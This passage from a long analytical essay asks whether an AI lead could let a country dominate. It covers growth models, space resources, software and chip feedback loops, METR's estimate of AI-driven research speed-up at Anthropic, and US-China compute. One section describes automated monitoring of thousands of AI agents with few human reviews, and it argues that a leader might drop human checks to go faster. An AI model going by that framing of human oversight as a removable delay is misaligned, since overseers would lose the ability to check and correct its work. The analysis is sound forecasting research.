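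He tentatively concludes that the leading country or bloc could probably outgrow everyone else, but only through a deliberate and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading, because copying is the objection he finds hardest to answer. This effort would leave the leader poorer than free trade would, but with a larger share of world output. His conclusion does not account for war, and a rival that expected to shrink to 1 percent of world output might attack before that happened.

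### Why most economists expect less

Most economists don't expect growth like this even from AI that can do nearly everything. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists between October 2025 and February 2026. In the most advanced of the survey's three scenarios, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, and robots can help in any home or factory. The economists gave this scenario a 14 percent chance. Their median forecast for American growth in 2050 was 3.5 percent a year if the scenario came true, compared with 2.5 percent in their general forecast.

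The modest case assumes one extra percentage point of growth, so the typical economist in the survey expects AI with the abilities of the middle case to have the economic effect of the modest one. A three-year lead would then be worth about 3 percent of output. The economists were far from certain, and their 80 percent range for growth ran from 1 to 7 percent. At 7 percent, a three-year lead would be worth about 14 percent of output. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey lists the economists' reasons for expecting a small effect, including that electricity and computers took decades to be fully used, that power plants take years to build, and that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth.

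Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, worked out a reason of this kind in detail. They treat production as a set of tasks that all have to get done, so that the scarcest task holds back everything else. How much it does so depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If tasks that account for a share s of national income became infinitely productive, output would rise by a factor of

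(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Jones and Tonetti suppose that AI makes cognitive work, about a third of the economy, infinitely productive. They set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3, and output rises by less than 20 percent. With σ at 0.75, output would more than triple, so the result depends heavily on σ, which economists can only estimate roughly.

If 5 percent of tasks always needed people, infinitely productive automation of the other 95 percent would multiply output by about 3.6, assuming an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of 0.3. Growth would then fall to the rate at which people get better at the remaining work, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5 percent a year. The leader would get its 3.6-fold gain first, but the follower would get the same gain a few years later, so the lead would eventually disappear.

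Jones and Tonetti also simulated future economic growth. If machines keep improving as they have in American business as a whole, growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, growth is close to 10 percent by 2040 and income becomes infinite around 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. The first result rests on an uncertain measurement, because they asked ChatGPT how many tasks firms had automated in each period. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT estimated, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

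*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) argues the opposite. In its model, discoveries in one field make research in other fields more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if these two effects together outweigh the tendency of new ideas to become harder to find. In a simple simulation, output becomes infinite within six years if AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors. The six-year figure doesn't apply to the middle case, which rules out runaway software research, but higher output would still pay for more research.

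The two papers disagree less than their headline results suggest. Davidson and colleagues accept that bottlenecks matter, but find that explosive growth still occurs if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, accepts that growth would accelerate once AI had taken over the vast majority of the tasks that hold output back. The papers disagree about how long that will take. 80,000 Hours argues that most economists get low growth because they model AI as a tool for workers, and that explosive growth is hard to avoid in a model where robots replace workers. That is true of the models, but it assumes that robots can do the last few tasks, which is the point in dispute.

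### Sunlight that nobody owns

A leader that had reached the limits of growth on Earth would lose its lead as others caught up, unless it had already claimed resources elsewhere. Davidson treats this as a separate argument. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so almost all of it can be captured only in space. A country with 90 percent of world output when it started to build industry in space might take 90 percent of the energy there. Its rivals could later copy all of its technology and still have only the remaining 10 percent of that energy.

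Expanding into space would preserve dominance without creating it. A country with 60 percent of world output might take 60 percent of the solar system and be no further ahead than before. To gain a larger share, it would need some advantage from arriving first or being larger.

*3 stages of competition for the long term future*, an essay on the EA Forum, argues that the first mover would have an advantage. Its example is a swarm of solar collectors around the sun, made from asteroids, in which the first collectors power the mining for the next ones. After four years, the first mover would have 80 times the collector area it started with. If it had spent $500 million at the start, a rival starting four years later would have to spend $40 billion to catch up. The first mover could also build closer to the sun and shade its rivals' collectors.

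The United States or China could afford the $40 billion, but according to the essay, a latecomer probably couldn't build and launch so much equipment in time. Commenters objected that hardly any of this technology exists and that no country with the means would let another start years ahead. Davidson, who also commented, suspected that the first mover's advantage came mostly from ordinary accelerating growth, and that growth on Earth might determine who dominates before anyone went to space.

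The United States does have a large lead in rockets. A November podcast episode from Forethought (2026) considered the prospect that SpaceX will give the country about 99 percent of the world's launch capacity once the company's Starship rocket is flying. Avi Parrack, a former Forethought researcher, and Davidson discussed whether Washington could lock rivals out of space, and whether that could make up for China pulling ahead in industry on Earth. Rivals could respond with jamming, hacking, lasers or strikes on launch sites. International law would do little to divide space resources peacefully. The Artemis Accords, which more than 50 countries have signed, are not binding, and Georgia Tech points out that they encourage countries to set up safety zones around their space operations without defining the term.

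### Signs of a middle path

*The future of AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, sets out five scenarios that range from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion. In "Big AI", the closest to a middle path, AI agents work like interns by the end of 2027, handling projects of several hours but needing frequent guidance. They speed up AI research by about 50 percent compared with 2024, but they can't come up with promising hypotheses themselves. Five American companies dominate, and Chinese companies are more than a year behind because they lack chips. In one of the two endings, American economic growth rises by a percentage point in 2028, and unemployment goes up as AI replaces programmers and paralegals.

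"Big AI" is a mild version of the middle case, since the scenario has no robot workforce and its extra growth is no higher than in the modest case. The American lead still matters, mostly because other countries come to depend on American AI. American companies hint that they might withdraw from Europe, and the threat is serious because losing their AI could cripple Europe's competitiveness overnight. But strategists on both sides think the agents are not yet militarily decisive.

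Several signs would help to tell the three cases apart:

| | Modest case | Middle case | Fast case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | About a point higher | Rises for years, eventually past 10% | Changes little, then jumps |
| Where growth appears | Software, services and data centres | Factories and building sites too | AI laboratories first |
| Share of adults in the workforce | Drifts down | Falls steadily for years | Changes little until late |
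| Progress in AI | Steady or slowing | Faster, perhaps by half | Years of progress within months |

Growth figures may be the slowest of these to show whether AI is replacing most labour. In Jones and Tonetti's simulation based on American business as a whole, growth looks about the same for roughly 75 years whether machines eventually take over every task or never do. Workforce figures should change sooner. About 62.6 percent of American adults were working or looking for work in 2025. In the survey's most advanced scenario, economists expected this to fall to 59.1 percent by 2030 and 55 percent by 2050, though they attributed only about half of the long-run decline to AI. The share of income that goes to the owners of machines and buildings, about 42 percent in 2023, is another useful sign, because it would climb towards 100 percent if machines took over all the work.

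The clearest difference from the modest case would be in physical industry. Estevao (2026), in *AI Can Lift Global Growth*, reports that American investment in computing equipment and software was 16.5 percent higher in the third quarter of 2025 than a year before, while construction and manufacturing lagged. In the middle case, robots would speed up both construction and manufacturing.

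## If AI takes over AI research

In the fast case, AI does the research that improves AI. Robots and factories take years to build, but a better training method works on the chips a laboratory already has, so AI could improve very quickly before the wider economy changes much. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design even better machines, because designing machines is an intellectual activity.

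Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes a software loop from two slower loops that run through chips. The software loop will probably start first, because all of its work happens on computers and AI companies can collect data on how their own researchers do it. It has four steps:

1. A laboratory builds AI that can do its researchers' jobs, and runs many copies of it.
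2. The copies improve the software, which here means everything except the chips, including training algorithms and artificial training data.
3. The laboratory uses the improved software to train a new model.
4. The new model is smarter or cheaper to run, so the same chips now do more research, and the loop starts again.

### When the loop speeds up

AI can keep improving the software behind it without progress accelerating. Each improvement gives the laboratory more research capacity, but researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so the next one takes more work. Let r be the number of times the software's efficiency doubles when the total research put into it doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

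Suppose that software twice as efficient lets the same chips do twice as much research. If r is 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes about 1.78 times as much research as the one before. The laboratory has twice the capacity, so it finishes in 89 percent of the time. If r is 0.8, the next doubling takes 2.38 times as much research, and even with twice the capacity it takes 19 percent longer. In general,

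time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last one = 2^(1/r − 1)

If the first doubling takes 100 days, the next two go as follows:

| r | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 100 days | 89 days | 79 days |
| 1.0 | 100 days | 100 days | 100 days |
| 0.8 | 100 days | 119 days | 141 days |

The difference is small at first. But the tenth doubling, which makes the software about a thousand times as efficient as at the start, takes 35 days if r is 1.2 and 476 days if r is 0.8.

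Davidson and Houlden estimated in 2025 that r is about 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. The third doubling would take 37 days at the top of that range and 800 days at the bottom. They based the estimate on how much research it took to make AI more efficient in the past. Epoch AI's figures for several fields of AI run from 0.8 to 3.5, and Davidson and Houlden adjusted for other kinds of progress, among other things. Forethought puts the chance that the software loop would accelerate on its own at about 50 percent, leaving aside regulation and conflict.

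Past progress is an imperfect guide because laboratories were also buying more chips. Some of the progress that looks like a return on research effort may have come from larger experiments, in which case r would be lower on a fixed stock of chips. In the best new evidence from 2026, however, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and saw no strong diminishing returns, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.) But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't calculate a new value of r from METR's findings.

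### Experiments, training runs and human checks

A laboratory could have a million AIs doing research and still lack the chips to test their ideas. Suppose a project takes one week of thinking and programming and three weeks of test runs. If AI did the thinking and programming instantly, the project would still take three weeks, so research would be only a third faster.

AI systems doing research could reduce the need for compute by choosing experiments more carefully, finding bugs before a run starts, stopping hopeless runs early and making software more efficient. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, concluded that progress could keep accelerating as AI improves AI software, despite the compute that experiments require, because workarounds are possible. Their argument is weaker than it may seem, because some methods that work in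 small models fail in large ones, and a laboratory can find this out only by running a large test. If experiments do turn out to be the bottleneck, the country with the most chips benefits, which helps the United States against China and hurts any small state that gets ahead.

Training a new frontier model also takes about three months. If AI progressed at ten times today's pace, each training run would have to accommodate two and a half years of progress at the current rate. With software ten times as efficient, a laboratory could train an equally good model on the same chips in about nine days, but that would use the gain to save time instead of to build a better model. It could also improve a finished model by fine-tuning, which takes much less time than training a new one. These delays make a sudden jump within days unlikely, but they still allow very fast progress over a year.

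The parameter r already accounts for the objection that good ideas get harder to find, because it measures how quickly they do. An r of 1.2 means ideas get harder to find but research capacity grows faster still. The value of r could fall as researchers use up the best ideas, and it must fall eventually, because no algorithm can improve forever. So even if the loop accelerates at first, it could stop accelerating well before any physical limit.

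Human checks slow the work too. If checks take 10 percent of the time the research originally took, and AI does everything else instantly, research can go at most ten times as fast. At 30 percent, the limit is about 3.3 times. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes human review of code as a new bottleneck at Anthropic.

A laboratory can remove this limit by letting AI do the checking. Anthropic already does this when it monitors its own AI agents, about 30,000 of which were working at any one time on its main internal platform in August 2026. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an automated system flags roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated review, and people review about 50 of the most serious cases. Human checks are therefore partly a choice, and a careful leader might keep them and lose time to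 a follower that does not.

### How much of the research AI does now

Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the figure as one of several that outsiders could follow over time. The figure is based on a scale from Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

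More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Anthropic got these figures from internal records, including Slack messages, and had its own models rate the work. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that laboratories have no standard method for such measurements and that AI may be a poor judge of work that AI has done.

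The index does not measure how much faster research goes. If Claude had done its 26 percent instantly and the rest had taken as long as before, research would have been only 1.35 times as fast. The true figure could be higher, because Claude also helps with most of the other work, or lower, because people have to supervise the tasks it leads. The index also does not measure whether Claude leads the work that matters most. Choosing what to try next is a large part of research. The Next Web reports that in an internal Anthropic test at difficult points in real projects, Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 51 percent in November 2025.

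### Twice as fast

METR estimated the speed-up at Anthropic, where its staff worked for eleven weeks, until late October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and saw internal data, including the scores of unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, but that the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

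The calculation relies on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4.

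METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the speedup. By that guess, if the pace doubled, it would have risen by only about 20 percent without AI. That is still far from a runaway loop, since people directed most of the work and AI assisted them.

The measurement has other weaknesses. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR acknowledged that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its staff had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially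 sensitive and could show others how to go faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. His reasons are plausible, but the redactions mean that readers have to trust METR's judgement.

Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the company's best internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers little weight because they came from informal polls on Slack and because one person's higher output does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. In a review of an earlier Anthropic report in May, METR (2026) had already criticised the company's staff survey for its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

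The amount of code a company writes is another clue. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argued that this implies researchers more than doubled their output. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and every piece of code needed a fixed amount of other work, even instant coding would only double the amount of code they produced, because the other work would fill their week. Since they produced eight times as much, Kwa reasoned, the other work can't be such a strict limit. A reader objected that easier coding lets a team test more product ideas without finding good ones any more often. Kwa's conclusion depends on the new code being as useful as the old, which is doubtful when code takes almost no effort to write.

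The evidence makes a speed-up of between 1.3 and 3 times at Anthropic fairly likely, which is faster than some specialists expected. Thezvi recalls that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt predicted 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and puts the measured pace several months ahead of the scenario *AI 2027*.

So far, the speed-up does not seem to have left followers behind. The best open-weight model in December 2026 trailed public closed models by about three months, about the same lag Epoch AI had found in October 2025. If a rival had started three months behind and kept to the old pace while the leader went twice as fast, it would have been seven or eight months behind after a year. The followers may have sped up too, through their own AI or by copying. Or the leader's gains may still be hidden, because public comparisons leave out unreleased models, and the acceleration at Anthropic is clear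 only when those are included.

### What happens to a lead of 3, 6 or 24 months

Suppose AI takes over the leader's research, and the leader's progress immediately jumps to three or ten times today's pace. The follower is 3, 6 or 24 months from the same point, continues at today's pace until it gets there, and copies nothing from the leader. The table gives the gap in capability as the number of months the follower would need to close it at today's pace.

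| Lead at the start | Leader's pace | Gap after a year if the follower never speeds up | Gap when the follower crosses the threshold | Largest gap if software gains soon run out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 times | 27 months | 9 months | 9 months |
| 3 months | 10 times | 111 months | 30 months | 30 months |
| 6 months | 3 times | 30 months | 18 months | 18 months |
| 6 months | 10 times | 114 months | 60 months | 33 months |
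| 24 months | 3 times | 48 months | 72 months | 44 months |
| 24 months | 10 times | 132 months | 240 months | 51 months |

If the follower never speeds up, the size of the original lead hardly matters. At ten times today's pace, the leader adds 108 months to its lead in one year, whether it started three months ahead or 24. This assumes the follower stays at today's pace even after it reaches the level at which the leader sped up.

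More realistically, the follower crosses the threshold later, and the original lead matters a great deal because it determines how long only the leader benefits from faster research. If research becomes ten times faster, a leader with a three-month lead makes 30 months of progress at today's pace before the follower speeds up. With a 24-month lead, it makes 20 years of progress. Once both move at the same speed, the follower is as many months behind as at the start, but the gap between their AIs is much larger.

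Leopold Aschenbrenner says the coalition had a lead of 20 to 30 years in the 1991 Gulf War, and only the 20-year gap reaches the low end of that range. A leader three months ahead would need AI progress to run at 80 times today's pace to turn that lead into 20 years. These figures measure only progress in AI, and a leader with brilliant weapon designs would still have to build the weapons.

The follower may also speed up less than the leader did, because it has fewer chips on which to run AI researchers. Suppose the leader automates its research six months before the follower and then advances at ten times today's pace, while the follower reaches only five times. When the follower automates its research, it is behind by 60 months of progress at today's pace. Half a year later, the gap is 90 months, and the follower would need 18 months to reach the point the leader has already reached. An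 advantage in compute can therefore turn a six-month lag into a longer one, and China has far fewer AI chips than the United States.

### When software gains run out

Forethought estimates that AI software could become about a trillion times as efficient before it reaches physical limits. The first AI as capable as top human experts might take 100,000 times as much computation to train as a person uses to learn, so matching the brain's efficiency would account for that much of the improvement. The other ten-million-fold improvement would come from going beyond the brain, and is largely guesswork based on interviews with people who suggested possible gains. In the discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson accepted that the uncertainty about the limits was far wider than he had assumed in his simulations.

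In early 2025, effective compute for training was doubling about every three months. At that pace, a trillionfold gain, which is about 40 doublings, takes ten years. If software can improve no further than that, better software alone could not produce the 20-year gap in the table. The leader would reach that limit within a year, when it was about 11 years ahead, and any further progress would have to come from more or better chips.

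The burst could end much sooner. In one scenario that Forethought considers fairly plausible, software improves about a thousandfold before progress slows down. That equals 30 months of progress at the early 2025 pace, so at ten times that pace the leader makes all of those gains in three months. The last column of the table assumes that the leader then returns to today's pace. When the follower later goes through the same burst, the gap shrinks back to its original size.

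This leaves the leader limited time to use its advantage. If it started 24 months ahead, it would be 51 months ahead after three months and would keep that lead for another 21 months. If it started six months ahead, its lead would peak at 33 months, also after three months, but would start to shrink three months later. If it started three months ahead, the follower would begin to catch up as soon as the leader's burst ended. If both the lead and the burst were short, a government would have very little time even to decide what to do.

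### Could a small state win?

Kokotajlo claimed that a country as small as Israel could outgrow the rest of the world if it had a long enough head start in an intelligence explosion and was left in peace. He was sure that a head start of years would be enough and thought months might be. In his example, Israel would first earn money abroad from products made by its superintelligent AI, such as drugs, films and software. It would spend the money on minerals and other materials, convert its factories to make robots and use the robots to build better factories. By the time the United States was converting factories to make its first robots, Israel would already be mass-producing far better robots and weapons.

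Kokotajlo added that Israel would eventually have to use this advantage to conquer territory or expand into space, because otherwise other countries would catch up. In his scenario, a small state has to win a race in software and then a race in industry.

Davidson replied that laggards would catch up once software gains ran out, as long as the industrial build-up still had years to go. Kokotajlo thought that by the time others had equally good AI, the leader might already own more than half of the world's physical capital, weighted by how useful it was for further growth, and could stop trading with them.

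Davidson agreed that a leader that got so far within six months of the end of the software burst could outgrow the world, but he was unsure that factories and robots could double in less than three months so soon after it. The growth rate a country would need depends heavily on its size. If other countries' capital doesn't grow, a country with a quarter of the world's capital has to triple its own to match everyone else, and could do so in six months by doubling it about every 115 days. A country with half a percent, which is roughly Israel's share of world output, would have to multiply its capital 199-fold, which would mean doubling it about every 24 days.

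Kokotajlo considered an even faster scenario, in which superintelligent AI designs and builds molecule-sized machines within three months. He put its probability between 5 and 50 percent, and Davidson agreed that it was above 5 percent. Davidson also thought a quick industrial build-up would be more plausible if AI took over research later, because robotics would have had more time to improve.

Davidson also asked why the winner would be a country at all. An Israeli AI company would trade with some firms in Israel and many more abroad, so its technology would enrich other countries too. Israel would pull ahead of the world only if the company outgrew the world by itself, or if the government took control of the company and directed its work toward Israel. Kokotajlo had assumed the company and the government would cooperate closely, but he thought the company might outgrow the world on its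 own.

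## If AI designs and builds its own chips

Once better software stops producing large gains, AI can keep improving only through better chips or more of them. AI could help with both by designing chips and by building and running the factories that make them. This work is much slower than writing software, and most of it happens outside the United States. A country that led during a burst of software progress might therefore need other countries' factories to stay ahead.

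### How an advanced chip is made

Chip design is mostly desk work. Engineers at a company such as Nvidia decide how to arrange billions of tiny switches, called transistors, and test the arrangement in simulation. Nvidia owns no chip factories, or fabs, so it sends the finished design to another company, usually TSMC. According to *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026*, TSMC did about 90 percent of the world's advanced chip manufacturing in 2024. A leading-edge fab costs more than $10 billion, and the air in its production rooms must contain a thousandth as many particles as the air in a hospital operating theatre.

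The fab builds the chips in layers on thin discs of silicon called wafers. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive coating, and other machines add or remove material along the pattern. The layers with the finest patterns need EUV light. Inside an EUV machine, a laser hits tiny droplets of tin to make them emit this light, and mirrors from the German company Zeiss direct it onto the wafer.

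In the March 2026 podcast interview *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, works out how many EUV machines AI needs. One gigawatt of data-centre capacity filled with Nvidia's Rubin chips takes about 55,000 of the most advanced wafers, and each wafer passes through an EUV machine about 20 times. The memory and other chips bring the total to about two million passes. A machine that handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 percent of the time makes about 590,000 passes a year, so building a gigawatt a year takes about three and a half machines. Together those machines cost $1.2 billion, and the data centre costs about $50 billion. Patel expects the supply of EUV machines to become the main limit on AI compute by 2028 or 2029.

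AI chips also need memory that can feed them data fast enough. Manufacturers make high-bandwidth memory by stacking memory chips and running wires vertically through the stack. The newest stacks move data 20 to 40 times as fast as ordinary memory connected along the same edge of a chip. They are expensive, and Patel estimates that memory accounts for about 30 percent of the big American technology companies' capital spending in 2026.

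| Step | Main companies | Where they are |
|---|---|---|
| Designing AI chips | Nvidia, Google, AMD; Huawei in China | United States, China |
| Building EUV machines | ASML | Netherlands, with key parts from Germany and the United States |
| Making advanced processors | TSMC, well ahead of Samsung and Intel | Taiwan, South Korea, United States |
| Making high-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |

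### Two loops through the factories

Forethought describes two feedback loops in this supply chain. In the chip-technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. The same number of factories then makes better chips, which run more and smarter AI, which improves the chips again. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots also do the physical work, from mining the raw materials to building and running the factories, so the number of chips grows.

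Both loops are slower than the software loop. A fab can often start making a new chip design at once, but it needs many months to produce a large stock. A better EUV machine takes longer to have an effect, because ASML must build it and a chipmaker must install it. A new fab takes two to three years to build, by Patel's estimate, whereas Amazon has built a data centre in eight months. TSMC's first fab in Arizona took over four years to go from its announcement in May 2020 to volume production in late 2024.

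Suppose a company takes 24 months to design a chip and six months to make and install it in large numbers. If AI did the design instantly, the chips would be in data centres after six months instead of 30. Now suppose a fab takes six months to plan and 36 months to build and equip. If AI did the planning instantly, the fab would open after 36 months instead of 42.

If a country gained a one-year lead and started building fabs the same day, the follower would reach the same level of AI before the first fab opened. During its lead, the country could use only better software, better chip designs and fabs that already existed or were nearly finished.

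In the Forethought study, Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill estimated how likely each loop is to keep accelerating by itself and how far it could go. They call these estimates very rough and leave out regulation and conflict.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates | Room to grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip technology | Many months to make new chips | about 65% | about a million times |
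| Chip production | Years to build fabs | about 80% | about 100,000 times |

They put the chance at about 75 percent for software and chip technology together, and at about 90 percent for all three loops.

The 65 percent comes from the history of computing. Each time the total research put into hardware doubled, computing power per dollar doubled about five times. Doubling only the thinking would bring fewer doublings, because hardware research also needs laboratories and test equipment, but progress accelerates as long as it brings more than one. Much of that history covers decades when smaller transistors were also cheaper. Stanford University reports that the cost per transistor began to level off around 2012, and that designers have since relied more on specialised circuits and on packing several chips together. They can specialise a chip only so far, so the next doublings may well take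 more research than the historical average.

The 80 percent figure rests on the same reasoning as the robot economy in the middle case, which is that growth at least keeps a steady pace and accelerates if the robots also improve. Scarce materials could slow growth, though innovation has more than made up for scarcity in the past. The argument holds only if robots can do all of the work, including that of ASML's more than ten thousand suppliers.

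Today's kind of chip could become about a hundred times better. The rest of the millionfold gain would require getting close to Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. The energy that people can capture on Earth limits production. Forethought thinks chip production could conceivably double within days at some point, because fruit fly populations, brains included, can do so. But it concedes that a fly's brain can't run arbitrary software, and that flexible computing power might take longer to make.

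### What AI does in chipmaking so far

AI already does parts of chip design. Google has used AlphaChip, a system trained by reinforcement learning, to arrange the components of several generations of its AI chips, although outside researchers dispute whether it beats ordinary design software. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a way to simplify an arithmetic circuit, and Google put the change into a forthcoming chip. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the same year that the company's models had saved a lot of space on the chip it was designing with Broadcom. He added that human designers could have found the same savings but might have needed another month.

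In fabs, AI searches images and sensor readings for the causes of defects. Chip companies keep most of their data on this secret, so outsiders can't tell how much time AI saves. In the public examples, AI helps human engineers with single steps, and neither loop runs by itself yet.

### An estimate from inside a fab

An engineer who develops AI tools for one of Samsung's fabs in the United States thinks even AGI would do little for chip production. The engineer guesses that if AGI arrived tomorrow and did all office work at ten times human speed, the growth rate of chip capacity would rise by 20 to 30 percent over the next two to three years. The industry association SEMI had forecast that capacity for advanced chips would grow by about 14 percent a year from 2024 to 2028, so the engineer's guess implies a rate of 16.8 to 18.2 percent with AGI.

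At 14 percent a year, a capacity of 100 grows to 148 in three years. At 18.2 percent it grows to 165, about 11 percent more than at 14 percent. At the lower rate of 16.8 percent, the gain is only 8 percent. An advantage that small would not decide which country dominates, even if one country kept all of it.

The engineer's argument is based on physical limits. ASML's suppliers need time to make precision optics and other specialized parts, however well AI plans the work. Assembling an EUV machine and setting it up in a fab then takes seven to nine months.

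Test wafers take time as well. A wafer goes through thousands of steps, and a small change in step 50 can cause a defect in step 350. No simulation predicts all such effects, so engineers run real wafers, find out which chips fail, adjust the machines and try again. One run can take months, and a leading-edge process has usually needed one to two years of these runs. AI could find the cause of a defect much sooner, but it would still have to wait for each run to finish.

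Construction also takes time, because concrete needs about a month to reach full strength and some faults in new equipment show up only after it has run for weeks. Humanoid robots would not help much, because machines already do nearly everything in an advanced fab except maintenance and repair. The industry is short of technicians, but it can train people for entry-level jobs in about ten weeks.

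The engineer also lists what would count against this view. ASML might increase production from about 65 EUV machines a year to more than 200 within two years. AI might learn to predict defects without test wafers, or somebody might find a way to print advanced chips without EUV. Concrete that reached full strength within hours would also be evidence, as would an earlier case where automation eliminated physical trials in an equally complex industry.

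ASML's output is growing quickly. It shipped 48 EUV machines in 2025, according to Overclock3D's *ASML targets 25%+ increase in EUV machine shipments* (2026). ASML (2026) puts its capacity for standard EUV machines at about 65 in 2026 and plans to add 30 percent for 2027. It is looking into another 30 percent for 2028, which would bring capacity to about 110. Four months earlier, Patel thought that even a very aggressive expansion would bring the company to a little over 100 by the end of the decade.

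TNW's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster* reports that ASML is also cutting the time it takes to build and test a machine from about 22 weeks to 15 or 16, partly by testing less. The same clean rooms could then produce about 40 percent more machines if suppliers kept up. So part of what looked like a physical limit was caution after the industry's many busts, and ASML became less cautious once the orders came in.

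The engineer could reply that new machines add only slowly to the number in use, since chipmakers keep them for a decade or more. If there were 275 at the start of 2026, the middle of Patel's range, ASML's plans would bring the total to about 535 by the end of 2028. If AI somehow doubled the company's output in 2028, the total would be about 645, only a fifth more.

But the 14 percent baseline, which dates from June 2025, is probably too low now. SEMI (2026) expects sales of chipmaking equipment to rise by 23 percent in 2026 and reach a record $229 billion in 2028, and it has significantly raised its forecast for wafer-processing machines. Capacity grows more slowly than spending because newer machines cost more. Still, if capacity grew by 25 percent a year without AGI and by 32.5 percent with it, AGI would add 19 percent to capacity after three years instead of 11 percent.

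A more serious weakness is that the engineer counts wafers, while most of the growth in compute comes from better chips. Patel says Nvidia triples or quadruples its chips' performance every two years. Even tripling means a fivefold gain over three years, whereas 14 percent annual growth in wafers adds only about 50 percent. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because part of Nvidia's gain comes from larger chips and less precise arithmetic. But AI that shortened the design cycle would speed up improvement in chips, the bigger factor, and the engineer deliberately left chip design out. The estimate therefore gives good reason to doubt that a chip-production loop could transform anything within three years, but it has little bearing on the chip-technology loop or on what robots might build in ten or 20 years.

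### Compute in the United States and China

The United States starts with about five times as many AI chips as China. In *Why America Wins*, the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, expected the American and Chinese shares of the world total to stay at about 75 and 15 percent through 2027. Chinese companies were spending about a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones in 2025, and export controls made compute about 60 percent more expensive for them. By those figures, American companies were adding about 6.4 times as much compute as Chinese ones, so the five-to-one gap would slowly widen.

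The gap between the two countries' largest projects could be much smaller. Google had about 15 percent of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI between 5 and 10 percent and DeepSeek barely 1 percent. If China pooled two thirds of its chips in a single national project, it would have 10 percent of the world's compute. The AI Futures Project expected the leading American company to have 15 to 20 percent by then, so the company's advantage would be at most two to one. That would be a narrow margin for turning a short lead into lasting dominance, though the United States could pool its chips too.

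Export controls have slowed China without cutting it off. Chinese companies still get compute through smuggling and renting abroad, but less of it for their money. The American agency that enforces the rules had a budget of only about $200 million. The US has also alternately tightened and loosened the rules. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a chip one generation behind its best, to approved customers in China.

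China is replacing foreign chips with its own. Huawei estimates that its Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to the Vietnamese outlet Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*, but the company gave no sales figures. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports that analysts expect domestic chips to supply 90 percent of the Chinese market. A larger domestic share doesn't necessarily mean more compute, because the share also rises when China buys less from Nvidia.

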